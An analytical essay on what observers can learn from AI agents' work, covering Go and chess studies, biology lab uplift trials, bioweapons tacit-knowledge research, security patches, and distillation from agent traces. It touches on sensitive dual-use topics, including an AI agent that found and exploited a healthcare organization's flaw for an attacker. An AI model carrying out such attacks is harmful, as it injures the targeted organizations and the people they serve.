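Professional Go players have learned from machines. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used another superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The grade measured how much each move reduced the player's estimated chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017.

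The professionals seem to have learned something general that they could apply in new positions, rather than just memorizing the programs' moves. About 40% of their moves matched the program's choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the data had played before.

Professional Go players seem to have learned little from seeing AlphaGo's moves alone. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For the first 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, players could study its moves but not how it had evaluated the alternatives, and their decisions hardly improved. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero appeared, followed by similar ones, and players could now see a program's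 estimate of the chance of winning after any move and the replies it expected. Their play in the first 50 moves then improved markedly. Players who could not use the programs because of military service did not improve.

Seeing the actions alone therefore did little for these experts. But by the end of the period, players had also had more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. And besides showing evaluations, the new programs let players enter any position and try out alternatives, which is closer to having a tutor than to watching an expert.

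Even when an agent's reasoning is hidden, observers may learn more from its work than professional Go players could from AlphaGo's moves alone. The log of a program repair includes test results, which give the reader some evidence of whether the agent's changes worked, whereas the merit of a Go move may not become clear until much later in the game.

A chess study provides a smaller and more direct test. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for patterns of play absent from human games. Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these patterns, studied the lines of play AlphaZero had calculated for them, and then attempted new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. The lines included some alternatives AlphaZero had considered, but no explanation in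 words.

The smallest of these gains amounts to one more correct answer out of 16. The study had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also chose especially clear examples and kept only patterns they had managed to teach to another AI system. The grandmasters therefore saw something more like a worked example than the record of an ordinary game.

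### A strategy that spread through moves alone

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people can learn a strategy from a machine's actions without any explanation. Their 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network, where each move added or subtracted points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach seven rewards of 400, for a total of 2,650.

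In 15 all-human groups, only one participant in 600 worked this out. A simple learning program found it in under five minutes by playing on 1,000 networks. Brinkmann and colleagues put three such programs into the first generation of each of 15 other groups, followed by four generations of people who each learned from the one before.

Each learner picked a demonstrator after seeing the candidates' average scores, and most picked the highest scorer. The learner then watched a replay of the moves without any written advice, copied them, tried the same network alone and received feedback. After doing this with four networks, the learner played new networks for the next generation to watch.

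In 9 of the 15 groups that included machines, people used the winning strategy in every later generation. In the other 6, it lasted at least one generation and then died out. About 30% to 50% of people in each later generation could also describe the strategy in writing. Every network was different, so they had not just memorized a route.

People could learn from actions alone here, unlike in Go after AlphaGo. One likely reason is that the strategy, taking small losses early to reach large rewards later, can be stated in a sentence. Learners could also see whose play was worth copying, and they practised with feedback. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long and precise sequences of moves were too difficult for people to learn and pass on.

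Some software work meets these conditions. A reader can try a repair on a copy of the program and run the tests to see whether it worked. The general strategy behind the six-step repair also fits in a sentence. But that makes it easy to explain, and Brinkmann and colleagues had no group that read an explanation instead of watching. Their experiment shows that people can learn from a machine's moves, but it doesn't show that they learn more by watching than by being told.

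### Carrying a procedure to a new purpose

The participants in that experiment applied what they had learned to new networks, but they were still playing the same game. Someone who learns a procedure from an agent's harmless task must apply it to a task with a different aim. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak reported the classic experiments on this kind of transfer in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983).

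They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue they passed through. One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 1 person in 10 thought of this unaided. Other participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, but small groups can pass. He splits his army into small groups that arrive from all sides at the same time.

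Only about 30% of those who had read the story found the matching solution to the medical problem. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about 75% did. So most people could use the idea, and their main difficulty was noticing that it was relevant.

Someone who browses thousands of agents' logs with a harmful aim is in much the same position as the people who got no hint. They knew exactly what problem they were trying to solve, but most of them still failed to connect it with a story they had just read. The people who got the hint also knew that this particular story was worth using. The observer doesn't know which logs are worth using, and many of them will be useless to him.

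An observer who sets the agent's task himself is more like the hinted group. If he chose a harmless task because he suspected that it used the procedure he needed, he already knows where to look, but he may not know how to carry out the procedure and hopes to learn that from the trace. He probably has the best chance of applying the procedure to a harmful task, unless he can delegate that task to another agent.

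Even then, Gick and Holyoak's success rates probably overstate how often an observer would succeed. Their story was short, stated the solution outright and closely matched the medical problem, whereas an agent's trace may be long and may differ from the observer's task in important ways. Their participants also only had to describe a solution, while an observer has to adapt the procedure and make it work.

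Other features of agents' work could make the connection easier to notice. Two software tasks look more alike than a story about an army and a problem about a tumour. Gick and Holyoak also found that people who compared two different stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to apply it without a hint. Someone who reads many traces of the same kind of repair could also be more likely to apply the method without a hint, because the method is likely to be what the traces have in common.

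## Laboratory work and skills that are hard to put into words

Laboratory work is harder to copy than a series of commands, because two people who follow the same written steps may get different results. Some scholars of weapons proliferation argue that this limits the danger of published instructions, because much of the skill is tacit knowledge that stays with the people who have practised it. If they are right, observers will find an agent's work especially hard to reproduce in biology, where misuse could do some of the worst damage.

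### What weapons scientists found hard to pass on

The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented, and later designers would have to reinvent much of what was lost. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

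*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes the first tests at Livermore, which the United States set up in 1952 as its second weapons laboratory. Livermore's designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. They were also trying new materials and techniques, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain the failures. Dennis concludes that lacking tacit knowledge probably makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

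The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about biological weapons, based on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explains that biologists rely on what they see and feel, and may say cells look happy without being able to explain what they mean. Leading Soviet virologists at a new facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced colleagues to train them. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades. She adds in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme even further.

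She also argues that skill with one pathogen helps little with another, and that civilian expertise doesn't transfer easily to weapons work. Both claims count against the premise that an observer could apply a procedure from a harmless task to a harmful one. But her interviewees were describing how long it took to master a whole weapon, and an observer might need to learn only one difficult step.

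The same history suggests that tacit knowledge can pass between people who work side by side. According to Dennis, the Berkeley group published many papers on its cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without hiring somebody who had worked on the original. So it matters whether an agent's trace is more like a published paper or a colleague at the next bench. Like a colleague, a trace shows failures and recoveries, but a reader can't ask it questions or have it correct his technique.

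### The case that AI weakens the barrier

Tacit knowledge doesn't always stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but later anyone could buy a machine that did most of the job.

AI might speed up this process by putting experts' know-how into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used language models to describe the tacit knowledge of expert tutors, then gave the descriptions to novice tutors, who had to respond to students' mistakes. This kind of tutoring is already done in words, so it is much easier to describe than the handling of living cells.

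A beginner in a laboratory can also show an AI system a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, which no manual allows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is not convinced that such help removes the barrier. According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, her view is that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, likewise concludes that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts.

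Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer. Two trials have tested whether AI also helps novices with laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

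The tasks were a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants also did a warm-up exercise in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

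Only four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
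| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for keeping cells alive comes close. That difference is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have slightly lowered people's chances or more than doubled them, but a much larger benefit is unlikely.

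People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed every step except the final one in assembling DNA. The AI group also took about six days less to succeed at keeping cells alive. This suggests that AI helped people get started and past early obstacles, and that some of them might have finished if they'd had more time.

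It is harder to tell how much of the difficulty came from tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive depends on sterile technique and on judging their health by eye, the kind of skill Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed a rate of 53% when calculating their sample size. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because participants had to choose the right fragments and materials, and the models often got these wrong even though such information could be written down.

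Experts had expected much more success. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without. The virologists were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 16% and 8%. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups may be due to chance. But experts may well underestimate how hard a task is when they no longer notice how much they know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a former Soviet weapons scientist who assured her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon, then changed his mind when she asked him to go through the stages.

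### Why participants credited YouTube

At the end of the trial, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The AI group did so even though they had used AI more than any individual website. Between the second week and the eighth, they had also become less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped.

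Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than an exchange of text. This is plausible, because a video can show a beginner what a healthy cell looks like, which an expert may be unable to describe. If so, demonstrations provide uplift in laboratory work, and a safeguard that checks only an AI system's written answers would miss some of what people can learn.

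However, the finding is weak evidence for this, because the trial randomized access to AI, not to video. Everyone could watch YouTube, so there is no comparison group without it. The ranking also compares one dominant video site with several competing AI models, and people who found AI helpful may have split their votes. People are also poor judges of what they have learned from watching, as Kardas and O'Brien's dart throwers showed.

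The AI group may also have made poor use of the available visual help. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, although those who uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to keep their cells alive.

Even if the videos did help, an agent's trace might not. A teaching video shows somebody's hands, and its maker has usually chosen what to show and explained why. The trace of an agent that plans experiments is mostly text. Anyone with an internet connection can also watch YouTube, so an agent's work would provide uplift only if it taught something that existing videos don't.

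A proper test would give everyone written instructions and randomly assign some people to watch a video as well. Adding a third group that watched a recording of an agent's work instead of the video would show whether people learn more from the agent than from an ordinary video.

### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, which now also does biological research, ran the other trial with ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked them to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

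Three of the five people with AI completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A laboratory test then found the intended product in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other, so the final difference was one person. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and makes it harder to tell what the AI contributed.

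The staff's observations may be more useful than the scores. In earlier practice runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could process video and speak, because Romero-Severson and colleagues thought this might help untrained people more than text. Most found it distracting and went back to reading instructions. The model also kept referring to a red button on machines that had none. This suggests that adding pictures and sound won't automatically pass on practical skill. It doesn't contradict the YouTube result, because an AI system commenting on a beginner's work differs from an expert demonstrating it.

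Because novices get stuck operating laboratory equipment, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a safeguard: models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common equipment. This would also inconvenience many students.

### Novices or trained people

Both trials studied beginners, and there is some dispute about whether they are the right people to study. Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial, says it directly addresses only one threat, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work he couldn't otherwise do.

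There is a good argument for studying trained people instead of novices, because they will probably benefit from a new model first, and a warning from trials with novices could come too late. Trained people already have the manual skills, can recognize a wrong answer, and may lack only one piece of knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines.

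The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 to 1 and the same tiny share of each group wants to cause an outbreak. A trained biologist would then have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose an equal threat. That may be true if hardly any novice could succeed, but with so many novices, even a small improvement in their chances could matter.

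Trained people seem more important to the question of what observers learn from harmless work, since someone who has never held a pipette probably couldn't adapt a procedure after seeing it. A technician who has learned sterile technique might get a lot from a record of how an agent tracked down the cause of a failed experiment. We can infer little about her from Active Site's results. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect depended on biology experience, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques.

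Righetti expects trials with experts to be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define in original research, and dual-use work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly from one another. Researchers could partly account for this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results. This design would work less well for testing demonstrations, because someone who has watched a technique can't forget it before starting the second task.

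Newer models may do better than those in either trial. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters who had seen the results to predict a repeat of the Active Site trial. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the models the first time and may have overcorrected. Righetti wants such trials about every six months. The September review still described the evidence on AI's help with laboratory tasks as mixed.

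### What the trials taught their participants

A trial like this teaches people some of the skills it measures, so its designers face a small version of the problem that agents pose.

Hong and colleagues dealt with this mainly by keeping the tasks separate. They chose low-risk materials that were biologically unrelated from one task to the next, so participants never carried out a complete process. Staff taught them safety and the general use of AI, but no laboratory techniques. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, and outside experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results before authorizing publication.

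Participants learned less about how the steps fit together because the tasks were separated. The separation also made the trial less realistic, and Hong and colleagues warn that success at the individual tasks doesn't show that someone could complete a whole project. It didn't stop participants from acquiring general skills, and 95 of them showed that they could keep human cells alive. But universities teach many students the same skill, so the additional risk was probably small.

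Romero-Severson and colleagues advise putting safety first when choosing a task. The task should involve no hazardous materials and produce none even if a participant makes a likely mistake. This protects people in the laboratory, but it doesn't address what they might do later with what they have learned. Choosing a common and widely taught procedure protects better against that.

### When robots do the handling

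Automated laboratories could let an observer see the physical steps of an experiment. When an agent designs an experiment and a person carries it out, the trace contains the instructions and the results but not the person's technique. A robot needs explicit commands for its movements, so its software can also record the physical steps.

OpenAI tested a robot of this kind during a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that its GPT-5 model repeatedly proposed changes to a standard way of copying DNA in bacteria, scientists tried them, and the model used the results to propose more. The best combination was 79 times as efficient as the original. OpenAI chose a harmless system for the work because of the risk that such abilities pose.

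The robot worked from a procedure written in plain English. A language model converted the procedure into actions, and cameras located the equipment. OpenAI compared the robot with human scientists on the standard procedure and on an early improved version. The improved version raised the scientists' yield 2.39-fold and the robot's 2.13-fold, so the written procedure conveyed most of the benefit. But with either version, the robot's yields were about a tenth of the scientists'. OpenAI attributes this gap partly to the precision of the robot's liquid handling and temperature control, and partly to the nuances of how people handle cells.

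Someone who studied a complete record of the robot's work could therefore have learned what GPT-5 had discovered, but not what made the scientists' hands ten times as productive. If engineers close that gap, the robot's commands will make a tacit skill explicit. The owner of a similar robot might then copy it directly, much as laboratories now buy PCR machines. A person working by hand would still have to practise, so access to suitable equipment would matter more and skill less.

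Larger automated laboratories already exist. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had a model design successive rounds of experiments for an automated laboratory to run. Such a laboratory could produce far more records than any person would read, so the observer best placed to learn from them may be another AI system.

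## Software repairs that reveal the flaw they fix

Software attackers already learn from other people's harmless work, and they can do so without the equipment and manual skill needed to copy laboratory work. The clearest example is the security patch, an update that repairs a flaw someone could use to break into a program.

### What a patch gives away

A software patch protects everyone who installs it, but because it changes the part of the program that was wrong, it also gives a knowledgeable reader an idea of where the weakness lies on every computer still running the old version. Thieves can similarly learn which cars to try from a recall over a faulty door lock. A software maker can't avoid this by keeping the patch private, because then nobody could install it.

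*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a November report in which Google said hackers were using language models and agents to work backwards from security patches to the flaws behind them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited already patched flaws without human input.

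If an agent makes the repair, its trace may reveal more than the patch does. The agent in the six-step repair began by reproducing the failure. An agent that did this with a security flaw would record how to trigger it, and if it were GitHub's agent, anyone with access to the project could presumably read that record. Google's findings are about patches and don't show that attackers have learned from agents' traces.

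### How soon attackers use a flaw

The security company Rapid7 measures how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its publication, using the list of exploited flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports Rapid7's finding that in 2025 the median time from publication to appearance on that list fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

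*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a longer list compiled by Garrity's company, VulnCheck. The median for that list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The medians for the two lists are far apart, probably because the lists differ so much. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 of the newly listed flaws on decoy computers it had set up, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

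A falling median doesn't prove that attackers are getting faster, since it would also fall if they exploited fewer old flaws. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same number as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025.

Some attackers exploit a flaw too early to have learned of it from its publication. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Most of these attackers presumably found the flaw themselves or got it from someone who had. A few may have learned of it from a patch, because developers sometimes release a repair before anyone publishes a formal record of the flaw.

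Even when exploitation comes later, these figures don't show what the attackers learned from. They could have studied the patch, read the published description, copied someone else's attack or found the flaw independently.

The sources disagree about how much of the change is due to AI. Rapid7 credits AI and automation with speeding up attacks in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Garrity considers the impact real but modest, and the warnings overhyped. Published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws.

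Garrity's data end in June 2026, and he notes that exploitation often comes months or years after publication. Later reports are more worrying. On November 3 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. There is good reason to think AI is making attacks more common, but it is less clear that AI has shortened the time between disclosure and exploitation.

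### One flaw or a general skill

A patch reveals a weakness in a specific place in certain versions of a program. In Bostrom's terms, this information is closer to a data hazard than a template hazard. Someone who learns it may be able to attack that program but is not necessarily better at finding flaws in other programs.

When many programs contain the same mistake, a repair to one also shows observers a weakness in the others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that in such cases the company aims to notify everyone affected before the finding becomes public. Someone who studied thousands of patches might also gain a general skill in recognizing the kinds of mistakes programmers tend to make. Figures on when attackers exploit individual flaws can't show whether anyone learns this way.

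Attackers can become more capable without learning anything new, as the NCSC's November statement on "agentic offensive frameworks" shows. These frameworks are software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Developers built them for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organization's systems to find weaknesses, so the frameworks are themselves dual-use. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". It still described "an uplift in capability", because agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

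An attacker who uses an AI agent may need to know little about hacking. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike on the hacking of a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. This supports the objection that wrongdoers will delegate harmful work instead of learning to do it. The analyst said such attackers trust the model's training data and the software around it, so any learning that matters has already happened inside the AI system.

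### Who should hear about a flaw first

Most people who find flaws in other people's software now practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately and set a deadline, traditionally 90 days, after which they will publish the flaw. If the maker releases a patch in time, the finders may wait a little longer before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. The main alternative is full disclosure, which means telling the maker and the public everything at the same time.

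The dispute is older than software. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs publicly picked two of Britain's most respected locks, and some complained that he was helping burglars. Supporters of openness replied that burglars already knew more about picking locks than honest people could teach them.

Supporters of full disclosure make the same point about hackers, and Garrity's figures give them some support, since attackers had already used around a quarter of the exploited flaws by the day of publication. While a flaw stays secret, users keep trusting a program that criminals may be breaking into. If users knew about the flaw, they could switch off the faulty feature or watch for intruders. Publicity also puts pressure on makers who would otherwise delay an expensive repair.

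Supporters of coordination answer that attackers never exploit most flaws, so publishing one before a repair exists may create a danger. Many users couldn't do much with the warning, because they can't fix the program themselves and depend on it, as a hospital that can't easily stop using its records system for a month does.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely attackers are to know of a flaw already or find it soon, and about how long software makers would delay a fix without public pressure. A deadline is a compromise, but it can lead to conflict. Tech Brew describes a 2015 dispute in which Google held Microsoft to a rigid 90-day limit and published a flaw in Microsoft's software.

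AI strengthens the case for warning people early, because a flaw won't stay secret as long if cheap agents can find it too. It also strengthens the case for giving makers more time, because agents find flaws faster than people can repair them.

### When agents find flaws by the thousand

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools. The company also uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, which on November 2 stood as follows:

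| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Only about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch. Some of the reports may be false alarms, since most went straight to maintainers without the outside check. Many are also recent, and maintainers need time to write patches. Still, people are the bottleneck at every stage after the first. Anthropic recounts that while its staff were validating the first flaw Claude had found in the Firefox browser, Claude discovered fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

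Anthropic follows the usual practice of reporting flaws privately to the software's makers and setting a deadline. The deadline is 90 days for flaws it reports before the end of 2026. From January 1, 2027, it will be 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with a target of 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic may grant short extensions and tries to agree with maintainers on a pace they can sustain. It generally waits 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details.

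This last delay applies only to the explanation of the flaw, since the patch is public from the first day. It worked well when only a few experts could identify the flaw from the patch. If attackers can have an AI system do that for them, as Google's report suggests, holding back the explanation gives users less time to install the patch.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings it hasn't yet described. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the text of the finding. Nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. The name of the affected project appears only when the disclosure period ends.

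Critics have said that Anthropic was slow to follow its own rules. When the ledger still had its original 1,611 entries, Garrity counted more than 150 findings that had passed their deadline without publication. VulnCheck had earlier complained that the policy appeared to contradict itself. The ledger had grown to 7,349 entries by November, but its size doesn't show whether Anthropic now publishes on time.

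The organizations in Project Glasswing at first had to keep their findings confidential. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the partners themselves had asked for this, and that it later changed the agreements so that key information could reach more defenders. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme left out most financial supervisors. Limiting findings to trusted people also keeps them from many people who need them to protect themselves.

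Other developers treat deadlines differently. In June 2025 OpenAI adopted a policy of privately reporting flaws it finds in other people's software, including those its AI systems find, but deliberately set no fixed timetable. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a repair and usually 30 more for users to install it. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing which product had a flaw, but not what the flaw was, within about a week of reporting it. Google included its flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, in the trial. The early notice gives businesses that rely on a product more time to prepare, but it also gives attackers a small hint.

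### Whether the lesson expires

What a patch reveals is useless to an attacker once everyone has installed it, but that can take years. According to Johnson, the NCSC said the recent attacks exploited known weaknesses that organizations should have patched sooner. Tenable (2026), a security company, says the gap between the disclosure of flaws and their repair is widening.

Faster patching would give attackers less time to use what a repair reveals. CISA now recommends patching the riskiest flaws in as little as three days. But rushing has its own risks, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues found when they reported on a series of technology failures in November 2026. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and this led to urgent calls for updates. On November 17 an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. The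 agency attributed this to routine maintenance, while Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to come back up after patching for the PHP flaws. The government and the companies affected by the other failures said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

Patches support part of the wider argument. Repairing a program is harmless, but the repair unavoidably reveals information that attackers need and use. Refusing harmful requests would not prevent this. However, a patch mostly reveals a fact about one program, so patches are weak evidence that observers can learn a general technique by watching harmless work.

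Patches are also unusual because the same release teaches attackers and protects their potential victims. Developers can therefore manage the risk mainly through timing, by warning the maker early and holding back details until people have updated. When a repair will take much longer to reach everyone, they may hold back more, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once people have updated, but a laboratory technique learned from an agent's trace keeps working, so delaying its release would only postpone the problem unless someone used the time to develop a defence.

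## What other AI systems learn from an agent's work

AI systems can learn from an agent's work more easily than people can. They can process far more traces than anyone would read, and a system with the same tools as the agent can repeat its commands without any manual skill. Developers already use traces to improve other agents, and several studies from 2026 measure the improvement.

### How a trace becomes ability

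The simplest method is to show the trace to a second agent as an example. The second agent's harness searches a collection of traces for those most relevant to the task and adds them to the model's context before it starts. An agent facing a broken program might then see the whole six-step repair, including the sweeping replacement that failed. The model doesn't change, so the trace helps only while it is in the context.

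A skill file records the method used in agents' work and leaves out most other details. To write one, an AI system compares several traces of that work and writes instructions based on what seems to have made it succeed, such as running the full set of tests before keeping any change. People can read the file, correct it and give it to any number of agents.

Whoever writes the file has to infer the method from the actions, which is feasible because different methods produce different actions. Geng and colleagues gave agents three different skill files for the same spreadsheet task, which was to count the elements of a table and enter the results in the workbook. With one file, the agent wrote formulas and then repaired the values they produced. With another, it worked out the answers first and typed them in. With the third, it closely followed a conditional rule in the instructions and checked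 the finished cells. An agent with no skill file reasoned its way to the wrong values. Someone who knew the three files could probably tell from a trace which one the agent had loaded.

Luo and colleagues point out that developers can also build know-how into the harness. A developer who had studied the repair could program the harness to reject any edit until all the tests pass. The agent would then follow the rule even if the model would have chosen otherwise.

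Distillation changes the model itself. Developers call the model that produced the traces the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. Let hₜ be everything the teacher had seen and done by step t, and aₜ the action it took next. Given the same history, the student assigns some probability P(aₜ | hₜ) to that action. In the most common form of training, a program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

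L = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ)

where the sum runs over all the steps in the traces. Suppose that after the full set of tests fails, the student gives a probability of only 0.1 to undoing the whole replacement, which is what the teacher did. That step adds 2.3 to L. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the step adds only 0.5. After thousands of such adjustments, the student may roll back a bad change in a program that appears in none of the traces. If the traces include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to produce similar reasoning as well.

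Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A student can therefore copy a method and then improve it.

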